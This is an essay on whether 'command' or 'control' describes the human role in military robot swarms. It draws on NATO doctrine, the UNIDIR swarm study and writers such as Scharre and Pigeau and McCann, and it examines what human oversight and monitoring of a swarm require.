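# Command versus control in military robot swarms: the dispute over terms and the meaning of human oversight

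## Robot swarms and the military meaning of command and control

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a shared goal. Armed forces want swarms of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats for work such as searching an area, guarding a perimeter or overwhelming an enemy's air defences. "Command and control", usually shortened to C2, is a much older military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces and checks the result. One person cannot steer a hundred robots at once, so software does most of the steering in a swarm. The people who build and study swarms disagree about whether "command" or "control" still describes what the person does, and some avoid the full phrase altogether.

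### What makes a group of robots a swarm

No single definition of a robot swarm is generally accepted. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) offer a workable one in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that drew on 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 specialists. Their working definition is "multi-robot systems within which robots coordinate their actions" to carry out a goal collectively. Because definitions are contentious in a forum whose purpose is to ban or restrict weapons, they added five features for recognising a swarm.

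The most obvious is *mass*, meaning many robots and few people. Some of the experts they consulted or cited would call two robots a swarm, while others want at least forty. A large swarm can overwhelm a missile site, but it is also easier to notice, and its robots are more likely to collide or lose contact. *Diversity* means that the robots need not be identical. OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, set out to combine aircraft and ground vehicles for missions in cities. Mixed swarms are reportedly harder to build than uniform ones.

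*Collective behaviour* is the feature experts agree on most. Simple interactions between robots produce complex group behaviour, as in an ant colony, which can do things no single ant could. Some specialists separate this from "teaming", in which each member has a role in a common plan, like a player in a basketball team. Others find the distinction useless. Both require *communication between the robots*. This may be explicit, over radio, Wi-Fi or infrared, which an enemy can jam or falsify. It may also be implicit, as when a robot uses a camera to keep its place by watching its neighbours, much as a fish does in a school.

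The last feature is *decentralisation*. The program runs separately on each robot, and the swarm's movement results from many local decisions, typically without a central computer directing them. A flock of birds needs no instructions from outside, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli insist that a robot swarm ultimately operates at the direction of people.

An example shows what the features add up to. Suppose an officer wants thirty drones to attack a radar station.

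- With thirty remote pilots, each flying one drone, the coordination happens among the pilots. If a drone goes down, one of them has to notice and tell another to take its place. This is expensive in people. By one estimate, keeping a single Predator (a large remotely piloted American aircraft) in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 of them.
- With thirty flight paths loaded in advance, one person can launch the lot. But a lost drone leaves a hole, because the others carry on along their own paths regardless. Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics was closer to this. An external computer commanded each of the 1,218 drones, and none of them made any decisions. The behaviour looked collective, but the drones were not collaborating.
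- With a swarm, the officer chooses the radar station and authorises the attack. The drones' software then works out which of them should strike, going by such things as distance and payload, and can work it out again after a loss.

From the ground, the three might look much the same. That is one reason why NATO had no agreed definition of a swarm in July 2022, when the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Defining the Swarm* (2022) appeared. The centre, which advises the alliance on air power, pointed out that different users need different definitions. A force that operates swarms needs one that covers command and control and the part people play, while a developer cares about the level of autonomy. Someone under attack cares how many machines are coming and how they move, and cannot tell whether a person is steering them. *Defining the Swarm* therefore proposed to start from outward appearance,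 and defined a swarm as a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. Under that wording, thirty drones on pre-programmed paths could well count as a swarm. This suits air defence but is little help to anyone asking who directs the machines. The UNIDIR definition is better for that question because it is based on what happens between the robots.

The same article suggests that swarm technology will probably let a person operate the swarm as a whole but will "not require (or even allow)" the control of any individual robot. Relieving people of that work is much of the point of a swarm, but losing the ability to do it matters for human oversight. An operator who sees one drone heading for the wrong building may have no way to turn back that drone alone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli take a similar view, though with varying confidence. In their summary,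 direct control of individual robots in a swarm is impossible, while in their introduction it is "most likely" impossible. Neither publication offers a measurement. Their claims are judgments about how such systems will be built, and a designer might choose to build one differently.

### Command and control in military doctrine

Military doctrine is official guidance on how armed forces operate and what their terms mean. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) defines command as the authority a member of the armed forces holds to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is the narrower authority a commander exercises "over part of the activities of subordinate organizations", or of other organisations not normally under that commander, and it carries responsibility for implementing orders.

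Command and control are both defined as kinds of authority that belong to a person. NATO stresses this for command, calling it an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" bound up with personal responsibility and accountability. The definition of control names a commander as the one who exercises it. In practice, a staff of officers often does the work on the commander's behalf.

In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), "command and control" is a compound term whose meaning differs from that of its parts: it can refer to a process, a capability, a system or a structure. (A new edition is in preparation; NATO C2COE (2026), the alliance's centre of excellence for the subject, hosted a drafting meeting in September.) An engineer can therefore use "C2" to mean a network of radios and screens, and an officer can use it to mean a chain of people, both within accepted usage. Friedman and Garard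 (2020), both US Marine officers, argued in *Clarifying Command*, however, that communications and computers are only the means of command and control, which is something people do.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli offer a shorthand for the definitions. Command is the "what", which covers perceiving the situation and deciding. Control is the "how", which covers passing the decision on, organising people to carry it out, and monitoring and assessing the outcome. The result feeds back into command, and this cycle, which they call the C2 loop, repeats for as long as the operation lasts.

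A commander decides, for example, that a bridge must be under observation by dawn. The staff write the order and send it to a reconnaissance unit, which sets off, meets fog and reports that it will be late. The staff compare the report with the plan and tell the commander that nobody will be watching the bridge at dawn. The commander can then decide to send someone else or postpone whatever depended on the bridge. Control is everything between these two decisions, and it includes finding out what happened as well as getting the order carried out.

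According to NATO, control ensures that an operation is going in the intended direction and changes course in time if necessary. The alliance's 2022 doctrine also lists assessing progress as one of the essential functions of command and control. The US Marine Corps goes furthest, with doctrine that Friedman and Garard report describes control in terms of feedback about the effects of an action. They propose that most of the US military should read "command and control" as "command and feedback", with exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

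Swarm engineers often use "control" to mean the algorithms that turn an order into the robots' tasks and movements. These algorithms can work perfectly while nobody is watching, but control in the doctrinal sense requires somebody to learn how the operation is going and have the authority to change it. The shorthand of command as "what" and control as "how" blurs this difference, because both kinds of control are a sort of "how". The statement that a person commands a swarm while algorithms control it may describe the software fairly, but in doctrinal terms it means that the software has a commander's authority and the job of checking the result.

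### Commander's intent and mission command

Military organisations have long let subordinates choose how to carry out a task. They do this through the commander's intent, a short statement of what the force should do and the conditions it must meet to succeed. According to NATO, the statement usually gives a purpose and one or more objectives, and it should respect the law and be clear about protecting civilians. Knowing the purpose helps subordinates adapt when events go worse or better than expected. For example, a subordinate who knows why a bridge matters can still act sensibly if the bridge is gone. In mission command, the practice built on the commander's intent, the superior supplies the intent, the resources and the limits, and subordinates decide how to act. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* describes it as a philosophy of leadership based on trust, shared awareness and an understanding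 of the commander's intent, with decentralised execution as its hallmark.

Friedman and Garard illustrate it with the American naval officer John Paul Jones. In 1778 his superiors authorised him to harass the country's enemies "in the manner you shall judge best". They did not know enough to plan a raid on the English coast and did not try to. Jones chose the harbour at Whitehaven and went in with small boats. The candles for setting the ships alight went out, which his orders had not covered. His crew did not need new orders to search the place for fire, find some tar as well, and burn ships anyway.

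Friedman and Garard call mission command a philosophy about how to carry out both command and control, so it replaces neither. NATO tells commanders to exercise "minimum control" over their subordinates, as far as the mission and the subordinates' experience permit, while remaining responsible for what those subordinates do. Commanders therefore keep some control. In the 2022 doctrine, subordinates communicate their own plan back to the commander, who may prescribe the method where political, legal or military constraints require it.

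The C2 loop and mission command also use "what" and "how" differently. In the C2 loop, the "how" is the commander's work of seeing an order through. In mission command, NATO speaks of giving the "what" without necessarily prescribing the "how", but this "how" is the subordinate's choice of method. A commander can leave that choice entirely to the subordinate and still do all the monitoring. Leaving "the how" to others therefore does not mean giving up control, though someone who hears control described as "the how" could easily conclude that it does.

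### Where a swarm sits among the levels of command

Most major armed forces distinguish three levels of command. At the strategic level, commanders advise political leaders and translate political aims into military objectives, along with the means available and the restrictions on using them. At the operational level, commanders turn those objectives into a campaign in a particular theatre and into concrete tasks. At the tactical level, they direct the use of units and weapons, often in contact with the enemy. The boundaries between levels are not always sharp, and countries draw them differently. Western forces tend to define the levels by unit size, while Russian forces tend to define them by the scope of the unit's mission.

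Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that a swarm operates at the tactical level, although the decision to deploy one may come from higher up. By the time it launches, people have set the objectives, gathered intelligence, developed the targets, chosen the weapon and decided the conditions for its use. Each step limits the choices available in the next, so an analyst who puts forward one target rather than another shapes what the commander will see. The two researchers therefore think that diplomats debating "human control", meaning the influence people keep over what a weapon does, have focused too narrowly on the final decision to attack.

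The scheme is harder to apply after launch. At that point, they write, one could argue that the swarm exercises tactical control over its own elements. NATO defines tactical control as the detailed and usually local direction of the movements or manoeuvres needed to accomplish a task. As a description of work, this fits swarm software rather well, since the software keeps the robots apart, chooses their routes, and sends one left and another right. Unlike the definition of tactical command, it does not mention a commander.

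But in the doctrine, tactical control is one of several degrees of authority that commanders delegate, and delegation has conditions. The commander who delegates keeps overall responsibility. Whoever receives the authority has a duty to act and must answer to that commander for how they use it. A swarm's software can direct the swarm's movements but cannot answer to anyone for them, so authority and accountability stay with a person even when the machines do all the manoeuvring.

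## Who avoids the term "command and control" for swarms, and why

The claim that swarm developers avoid "command and control" comes mainly from half a page in the UNIDIR study. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that the term is less common in civilian research than in military work. They add that even some military swarm projects deliberately avoid "C2", partly because people dispute the term, and that people also object to "control" on its own. Some experts would rather command a swarm, having the robots work together in line with a commander's intent, than control it "in a traditional sense" by sending digital commands to individual robots.

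The evidence for this is thin. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite only one interview, with an anonymous expert on 21 October 2019, as evidence that the term "C2" is deliberately avoided. As evidence of the preference for commanding, they cite an interview from the same date and a 2014 report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They do not name any project that avoids the term or say how many do.

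The study draws on a literature review and 21 interviews, all from October to December 2019, and on a focus group in Washington that discussed what control means for swarms. Its annex names 24 experts, including roboticists, officers and two journalists, and mentions five more who wished to remain anonymous. These sources help show how specialists talk about a young technology, but they cannot establish how common avoiding the term is, which the study did not set out to measure. The footnotes do not name the interviewees, so readers cannot tell whether the person who reported the avoidance ran such a project or had only heard of one. That person probably knew the subject well, since an interview of the same date is also the source for several technical passages in the study.

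Two months earlier, the engineer Osie David had said something similar in a U.S. Army (2019) article about its research on swarms of aircraft and ground vehicles. David said the Army wanted robust, flexible systems that could keep at a task, and was therefore "moving away from controlling through tele-operating and trending toward commanding". In teleoperation, a person remotely pilots or drives a single vehicle. David was describing a change in technique and did not ask anyone to stop using the word "control". The Army centre where David worked has the word in its full name, which begins "Command, Control, Communications, Computers".

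The Army also planned to keep checking on its swarms. In the same article, the swarm sends data back to the soldiers, who can then give it further instructions if necessary. That would count as control under doctrine, even though David calls the whole arrangement commanding.

### Swarm projects that keep the words

Other projects use the term without apparent unease. EuroSWARM, a European Union project of 2016 and 2017, involved universities and research agencies from Britain, France, Sweden and Greece. Verbruggen, in *European research on military swarms*, describes the project's task as developing a "command and control (C2) architecture" for swarms of sensors. The description comes from a list of 32 European projects, running to 2019, that uses the term three times. One of the other two projects aimed to build a C2 interface for ground robots that could withstand electronic warfare and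 handle swarming. The other aimed to link unmanned vessels and aircraft with the C2 centres of crewed naval units. Five more entries use "control" alone, including two for future fighter jets meant to control drone swarms.

Verbruggen warns that the list is neither representative nor exhaustive. The short descriptions are in Verbruggen's own words, so they show how one specialist writes about the projects rather than how the engineers talk. The other 24 entries do not count as cases of avoidance, because most of them do not mention who directs the robots.

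The US Office of Naval Research led a project called CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing) to make a fleet of boats identify unknown vessels and decide among themselves which boat should approach. The name includes "command" and "control" but not the phrase "command and control". It applies "control" to the software architecture and "command" to the robotic agents, which is close to the division that the anonymous expert favoured.

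Not all the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted avoid the term either. Ali Raz, an aeronautics researcher on their list, was the lead author of a 2019 paper proposing a "game theoretic machine learning C2" concept, in which autonomous systems collaborate to accomplish the commander's intent while remaining subordinate to people. Others describe nearly the same arrangement as commanding a swarm without controlling it. The study's bibliography also includes Jacob Beal's 2012 paper "A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms", in which command is evidently a way of achieving control.

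Scharre's usage is the most telling, because the UNIDIR study cites his 2014 report in support of commanding over controlling. According to the study, he calls in that report for new command and control *models* for swarms, which would reform C2 rather than rename it. In CNAS's *Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control*, the transcript of a webinar on joint military operations, Scharre used the full phrase freely and placed it "right at the heart" of the search for new ways of fighting.

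One apparently well-informed person reported deliberate avoidance of the term in 2019, and an Army engineer described a change in practice that fits the report. Nobody has shown that the avoidance is common. It may be more common than the published record suggests, since people who avoid a word seldom say so in print. A better test would be to compare one programme's documents over several years, or to find written guidance on which words staff should use.

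### The objections to the words

The only reason Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give for the avoidance of "C2" is that people dispute the term. They are right that it is disputed, since many countries merge "command" and "control" into one idea, and different communities understand that idea differently. But a dispute over a term can equally be a reason to define it. The same study found that specialists dispute "swarm" at least as much, and nobody proposes to stop using that word.

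The objection to "control" is more specific. To an engineer who has flown drones with a joystick, controlling machines means telling each one what to do, and nobody can do that for a hundred robots at once. This is a sound objection to teleoperating swarms, but it hardly affects the doctrinal meaning of "control". A general who controls a brigade does not give orders to each soldier, and NATO's definition concerns the activities of subordinate organisations rather than the movements of their members.

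Another objection, from swarm robotics, is that control implies a central controller. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, a study of how ideas about living systems shaped military robotics, traces this objection through the technical and military literature. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, whose 1999 book on swarm intelligence helped to found the field, wrote that in such systems "autonomy, emergence, and distributed functioning replace control, pre-programming, and centralization". Later researchers made the absence of central control a defining principle of swarm robotics, for practical reasons. If one computer directs every robot, an enemy can stop the whole swarm by destroying or jamming that computer, and each added robot increases the computer's workload.

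Roboticists still use the word "control," however. In 2021 Dorigo and Theraulaz, this time with Vito Trianni, wrote that "swarm control" comes from simple rules for how robots interact with one another and their surroundings. In 1999 they had described swarms as working without control, but by 2021 they were using the word for what these rules provide in place of a central controller.

Military command and control does not require a central controller either. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote Indian doctrine, which describes C2 as resting on "centralised intent and decentralized execution". They note that air forces often centralise control more than armies do, partly because they have fewer assets to share out, and that commanders adjust the balance to suit the operation. An engineer who rejects the term "C2" because it sounds centralised is therefore objecting to one style of C2. The term does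 have that association, though, and soldiers were complaining about it long before robot swarms existed.

### An older quarrel over "command and control"

In *Rethinking Command & Control*, two retired US naval officers, Curts and Campbell (2006), reported that the American military, its allies, companies and academics were still debating the definition of "command and control". They compared several definitions, including one from the Canadian researchers Pigeau and McCann, who treat control as the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. Curts and Campbell thought the armed forces might need to redefine the term, and suggested that it could be a relic.

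Curts and Campbell's reasons were almost the reverse of the swarm engineers'. They argued that traditional C2 worked well for experienced people who were largely out of contact, such as a ship's captain who received orders before leaving port and then had to use judgment. They feared that dependence on automation would replace this experience and autonomy with more centralised control, whereas David, the Army engineer, expected automation to free people from controlling machines. Both could be right, because a good network allows headquarters to interfere with every ship, while software aboard a drone can take over steering that no headquarters could manage.

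John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, are two of the best-known advocates of swarming, and they wanted to move away from hierarchy. According to Hälterlein, they wrote in 1997 that the traditional emphasis on C2 might have to give way to consultation and coordination across networks. They were more cautious three years later in an influential study of swarming as a military tactic, chiefly for human forces. They doubted that a real military swarm should lack central strategic control, because someone had to retain "topsight", an overall view of the situation. The newer vocabulary tends to leave out this part of control.

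David Alberts, an American defence researcher, proposed the most developed alternative to the term, "focus and convergence". Roughly, focus is agreement on what to achieve, and convergence is bringing everyone's actions into line with it. Alberts presented the idea at an international symposium on command and control in 2007. According to a blog post hosted by the software company SAP (2007), he conceded that traditional approaches to command and control could achieve both in certain situations, but saw an urgent need for new ones. In *The Agility Advantage*, Alberts (2011) used the phrase again as a label for work on "complex endeavors", large undertakings that involve many independent organisations.

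Alberts (2015), in *NCW to C2 Agility*, a set of slides for a symposium of the British defence ministry, spells out what is wrong with the older term. ("NCW" is network-centric warfare, the idea that forces fight better when networks let them share information.) In Alberts's view, "C2" had become synonymous with a set of assumptions:

- everyone recognises that someone is in charge
- there is a single chain of command
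- doctrine lays down how people interact
- information follows the chain of command
- planning concentrates on the military side of the mission.

Alberts meant "focus and convergence" as a way to perform the functions of command and control (C2) without a unified chain of command, without assuming control, and without the "baggage" of the term. He was thinking of something like earthquake relief, where an army works alongside ministries and charities that have their own aims and need not obey it. Calling this command and control can be misleading, and possibly rude.

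The argument doesn't apply well to swarms. The robots in an army's swarm have no aims of their own to negotiate over, and someone in the army is in charge of them. Most of the assumptions that fail for earthquake relief hold for an officer with a hundred drones. A swarm that pooled robots from several countries would be closer to what Alberts had in mind, but only because several governments would own it.

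Alberts does not seem to have wanted to drop the term for machines. In April 2015, a month after the British symposium, Alberts and Conley recommended C2 theory as a framework for designing autonomous systems and bringing them into operations, in a briefing for a Pentagon advisory board (*Agility C2 Approach Autonomy*, 2015). *C2 Theory* (Alberts, 2016) lists robotics, autonomy and control theory among the many fields that C2 theory draws on.

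A year after that briefing, military writers had much the same argument on The Strategy Bridge, a website about strategy and military affairs. Kurt Degerlund started it with *#Leadership*, an essay on the "death" of command and control. He argued that C2 assumes information must travel up to a commander and decisions back down, and that modern warfare was proving this model wrong. One reply, *Regarding #Leadership*, welcomed the essay but observed that Degerlund was describing what the US Army already called mission command.

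Steve Cornell, a British Army officer, defended the term "command and control" in *Command and Control is Alive and Well*, published by The Strategy Bridge. Cornell argued that if notions of centralisation and an all-powerful commander are unhelpful, people should drop them and keep the term. In Cornell's view, the leaders Degerlund admired had found new approaches to command and control rather than refuting it, and a highly centralised approach might even suit a large conscript army. Cornell defined command as creating focus and control as producing convergence, using words that Alberts had proposed as a way to avoid the term "C2".

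Not every critic wanted more decentralisation. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) objected that the US military had come to treat mission command as an end in itself. They argued that it favours decentralised decisions by default and does not help officers work out where control should lie. Swarm design could have the same problem, because a designer who starts from the principle that people command and algorithms control has decided where control will lie before anyone has looked at the mission.

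### Four meanings of "control"

Much of the disagreement continues because people use "control" in at least four senses. Suppose an officer sends forty drones to search a valley for a missile launcher and tells them to keep away from a village. The table shows what control would involve in each sense.

| Field | What "control" means | Who or what exercises it | In the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military doctrine (NATO) | Authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, with responsibility for implementing orders | A commander, often through a staff | The officer learns that drones are over the village and has them recalled |
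| Feedback engineering | Keeping something near a desired value by measuring it, comparing and correcting | A device, a program or a person | An autopilot detects that the wind has pushed a drone off course and steers it back |
| Swarm algorithms (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli) | Turning an order into the robots' tasks and movements | Software, usually spread across the robots | The drones divide the valley into strips and reassign the strip of a drone that crashes |
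| Diplomacy (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli) | The influence people keep over what a weapon does, with no agreed definition | Commanders, operators and others, at several stages | People decide beforehand where and for how long the drones may search, and whether they may attack |

A swarm can be under control in one sense but not in another. Suppose a programming error puts the village inside one of the search strips. The autopilots hold their courses in the wind and the software assigns the strips efficiently, so an engineer testing either would be satisfied. But if nobody tells the officer that drones are over the village, control in the doctrinal sense has failed. A diplomat would want to know whether anyone could have foreseen or stopped this, and would probably ask about "meaningful human control", the best-known of several phrases that governments and campaigners use without agreeing on what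 they require.

Feedback connects doctrine with engineering. Curts and Campbell present C2 as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which an engineer would recognise as a feedback loop. In a 2003 book that Hälterlein quotes, Alberts and Richard Hayes described control as making sure that behaviour stays within acceptable bounds or returns to them. They added that in a system with many independent actors, this "can only be achieved indirectly". Their definition suits swarms rather well because it does not require orders to individual robots, though someone must still decide what the acceptable bounds are and something must detect when the swarm has crossed them.

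Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that swarm specialists generally use "command" for the instructions people give and "control" for the algorithms that carry them out. They concluded that this was "not dissimilar" to military usage. That is about right for command, but whether it is right for control depends on who does the monitoring.

In Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's C2 loop, control includes monitoring the outcome as well as getting orders carried out. Swarm algorithms can take over much of the work of passing on orders and organising who does what. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also list "monitoring" among the things for which swarms need algorithms, along with formation, spacing and flight path, but they do not explain what these algorithms monitor.

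Software can check whether the drones have covered every strip of the valley, but it is much harder for it to detect that the search has become pointless because the launcher left an hour ago, or dangerous because families fleeing the fighting have moved in. Someone outside the swarm may know these things, but needs to know what the swarm is doing to see that they matter. Elsewhere in the study, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that control would be impossible without some feedback, and they cite a NATO passage in which commanders exercise control through processes that let them "verify the execution of their intent". An officer can verify this with an algorithm that divides up a valley only if its designers make it report and the officer has time to read the report.

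The swarm specialists' usage can be read more charitably. The study associates command with "perceiving and deciding", so a person who commands a swarm might also monitor it. The Army's plan fits this reading, since data flows back to soldiers who can change the instructions. If that is what people mean, calling the software's part "control" does little harm, because command includes the monitoring. But many descriptions of commanding a swarm include giving the order but not monitoring what follows. Once "control" refers to what the algorithms do, neither word clearly covers the person's job of finding out what happened, and a designer could easily forget to provide for it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say research is still needed on how a person can infer what a swarm intends and diagnose its problems. Swarm usage therefore matches their account of military control on passing on orders, but leaves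 open who checks the result.

### New words in 2025 and 2026

Hälterlein finds that military thinking about swarms has moved towards less centralised and less direct command and control, in which "teaming" often replaces "control". Hälterlein attributes this to information flowing both ways between people and swarm, so that each influences the other. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation, and Hälterlein quotes no one who chose "teaming" for that reason. Control in the doctrinal sense depends on two-way feedback, so such feedback is no reason to abandon the term. Hälterlein also wonders whether "control" is still appropriate, since the human operator becomes one node in a network. This may describe how information moves, but it does not settle who has authority over the other nodes.

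"Orchestrate", "task" and "direct" are other candidates. "Orchestrate" appears in the name of the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, an American effort to let people manage many drones at once. It suggests a conductor who shapes the whole performance without playing the instruments. "Task" and "direct" are barely alternatives, because they already belong to the ordinary language of command. NATO defines command partly as authority to direct forces, and its definition of tactical command, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reproduce, is the authority to assign tasks. There is no good evidence that anyone adopted these three words to avoid "command and control".

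*Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, keeps the old phrase but changes its meaning. Annett and Giordano argue that human approval of each strike comes too late, because software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person few real choices. They add that asking for approval at every step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They therefore propose building the commander's intent and limits into the software in advance, making authority "a continuously engineered property of the system".

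They express this as a spectrum. A function A(*f*) describes an AI agent's behaviour by how quickly its parts change. Purposes and policy limits change slowly, so they have low frequencies, while reactions to local events have high ones. A second function, W(*f*), sets the weight of each part according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions. Applying W to A gives S(*f*), the system's actual behaviour. W works like the tone controls on an amplifier, which can turn down the treble without changing the bass.

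This method is far from complete. Annett and Giordano use S(*f*) for the system's actual behaviour in the text, but for "supervisory constraints" in the caption to their diagram. They also do not show how to turn an order such as "stay away from the village" into a weight on a frequency. Their scheme treats a commander's intent as changing slowly, so it needs some way to handle abrupt changes, such as when a ceasefire begins.

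Annett and Giordano's proposal departs further from doctrine than the swarm engineers' usage does. The engineers use "control" for what the software does and leave command with a person. Annett and Giordano would place authority in the system's design, although NATO regards command as a human activity. They keep people responsible for designing, configuring and validating the system, and they extend a commander's authority to cover that work. But their article is about military AI in general, does not mention swarms, and keeps "command and control" in its title, so it is not evidence that swarm developers are giving up the term.

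## The argument for commanding a swarm through intent

Behind the reported dislike of the phrase "command and control" is a practical proposal. A person should tell a swarm what to achieve and what limits to respect, and leave the method to the machines. Paul Scharre has made the case for this more than once. Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, predicted a significant advantage for armed forces that work out how best to use swarms and develop the doctrine, training and command-and-control structures to support them. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, went on to ask what those structures might look like. Pieced together from his writing and that of people who agree with him, the argument runs like this:

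1. One person cannot direct a large number of robots individually.
2. The links between people and robots fail, or an enemy jams them.
3. Detailed plans break down in a fight that keeps changing.
4. Therefore the person should state the goal and the limits, and the swarm should work out the method.

### Numbers, jamming and broken plans

When Roght (2017), in *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, asked how many robots one person should control, Scharre said it depended on how the person gave the orders. Someone who assigns each vehicle one task at a time can handle fewer than ten, just as the leader of an infantry fire team can manage three soldiers but not twenty. But someone who gives one task to the whole swarm can handle a swarm of "basically limitless" size, because fifty robots and a thousand look the same to the user. Scharre compared this to small children playing football, who all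 follow the ball in a mob.

This argument is convincing about giving orders but less so about monitoring the results, because a person may be able to task a thousand robots without being able to supervise them. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) reviewed research on swarm robotics for European policymakers and found that each added robot makes a swarm harder to keep track of, while the number of possible interactions grows exponentially.

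The premise about communications is hard to dispute. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues observe in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that a system that needs constant instructions gives the enemy a radio link to attack. Scharre adds that an enemy cannot hijack a whole swarm at once if the swarm has no central controller. Robots that coordinate by watching one another are also immune to direct communications jamming. C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019) quotes US Air Force general David Kumashiro asking what mission command means when forces are "disconnected from the hive".

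A broken link can stop orders from reaching the robots, which is a good reason to give them authority in advance. But it can also stop their reports, so nobody may be checking how they use that authority. The limits that people set before launch then have to take the place of monitoring.

Scharre illustrates the premise about plans with the Allied airdrop over Normandy on D-Day, which scattered the paratroopers and wrecked their detailed plans. Small groups ended up around, behind and inside the German formations, and the Germans found them nearly impossible to counter. Scharre thinks guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you" can convey a commander's intent and still let soldiers adapt. In the interview he imagined small, expendable robots causing similar havoc. Troops who came across a robot scout would have to destroy it and move, on the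 assumption that the enemy had spotted them.

The analogy depends heavily on who received the order. Taken literally, the order made a target of every French farmer in Normandy, because none of them wore an Allied uniform. The paratroopers knew what the invasion was for, so nobody had to tell them to spare the farmers. A robot given the same order would be safe around farmers only if somebody had thought about them beforehand.

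Scharre admits that an entirely decentralised swarm could be harder to control, since its specific actions "would not necessarily be predictable in advance". It may also need several attempts to find the best solution, while a central planner could find a good enough one sooner. He therefore bases the choice of control method on factors such as how much people know about the task beforehand, how fast the swarm must react, how good the communication links are and how serious a failure would be.

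His conclusion is also milder than the slogan about commanding rather than controlling. He allows for one person who sets the goals, another who monitors the health of the vehicles and a third who approves particular high-risk actions, such as the use of force. The premises rule out steering every robot by hand but not this kind of supervision, at least while the communications link works.

*A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, a 2026 Cipher Brief column by Joey Gagnard, makes a more recent and bolder version of the argument. Gagnard writes that autonomy lets a commander "delegate control to a machine while maintaining command". The commander gives the machine a framework of authority but keeps all responsibility. The authority might cover only reconnaissance within a defined area or, in a war between major powers with no civilians present, extend to finding and destroying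 targets there. Gagnard expects this to keep constant pressure on an enemy who would otherwise use lulls to recover and to free the commander to think about larger questions, among other benefits.

Gagnard's own definitions make this division less clear. He says command consists of authority, responsibility and decision-making, and describes decision-making as translating high-level intent into orders that people can act on. But swarm software is designed to turn a general aim into particular tasks. By this definition, a commander who hands that work to a machine has delegated some of the command as well as the control.

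### Command as the expression of human will

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, worked out a much fuller theory of the two words. They began studying command and control in 1993, and after a year of reading and interviewing commanders concluded that neither officers nor researchers agreed on what the terms meant. They thought the official definitions, including NATO's, were circular, so they started from scratch.

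In 2002 Pigeau and McCann, in *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, defined command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk". The structures include weapon systems, terrain databases and even the chain of command. The processes include plans, rules of engagement and standard procedures. Feedback like a thermostat's is one small part of control under this definition.

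Control makes action quicker and safer, but every procedure excludes others that might have suited the problem better. People compensate through command, by inventing solutions when the procedures are not enough and deciding when to start, change or stop a procedure. This takes creativity and the will to use it. Pigeau and McCann illustrate the need for will with the work-to-rule, a protest in which employees do exactly what the rulebook requires. It disrupts a business because most businesses rely on their workers' good will to solve the small problems that no rule covers.

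The difference between command and control has little to do with rank. An officer who passes on an order unchanged is only controlling, while a soldier who is cut off from the unit and improvises is commanding, even with nobody to give orders to. Someone firing a rifle commands by deciding when to fire and controls by watching where the shots land and correcting the aim. If one person says when to shoot and another does the shooting, the first commands and the second controls.

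Pigeau and McCann's theory rests on the assumption that "only humans command". They argue that only people have the flexible thinking to solve unexpected problems, the drive to persist and the willingness to accept responsibility for the outcome. The claim about flexible thinking is weaker now than in 2002, because AI systems solve many problems for which nobody wrote a procedure, but the claim about responsibility does not depend on how capable the machine is.

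Pigeau and McCann's theory supports the division of labour in the argument for intent better than NATO doctrine does, because NATO doctrine makes control a kind of authority that commanders hold. In their theory, controlling includes carrying out established procedures, monitoring them and adjusting them according to an existing plan. Software that gives a crashed drone's search area to its neighbours does all three. But control must stay subordinate to command, so somebody must be able to start, alter and end what the software does. An officer who cannot recall a swarm after launching it has lost part of command as well as control.

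The theory supports the comparison with mission command much less. Pigeau and McCann describe mission command as an attempt to get the most out of human creativity, initiative and diligence. It works because the subordinates also command, as John Paul Jones's crew did when they searched Whitehaven for something that would burn. When a general gives an intent to a swarm instead of a captain, the general is the only one who can invent a way out of trouble, because the swarm is following a procedure, however elaborate.

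In a later chapter, Pigeau and McCann warn that control mechanisms, among which they include weapon systems, are brittle and generalise poorly beyond the conditions for which people developed them. This also weakens the premise about plans, because swarm algorithms are control mechanisms too. They can adapt where a fixed flight path cannot, but only within the range of situations that their engineers foresaw or their training covered. Outside that range, the software can fail just as a plan can, and it may give the officer less warning.

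### Explicit and implicit intent

In the later chapter, published in English's collection *The Operational Art* (2006), Pigeau and McCann define command and control together as "the establishment of common intent to achieve co-ordinated action". They use "intent" to mean an aim and everything it implies. A commander puts part of the intent into words (*explicit* intent) and, to save time, leaves the rest unsaid but expects subordinates to understand it (*implicit* intent).

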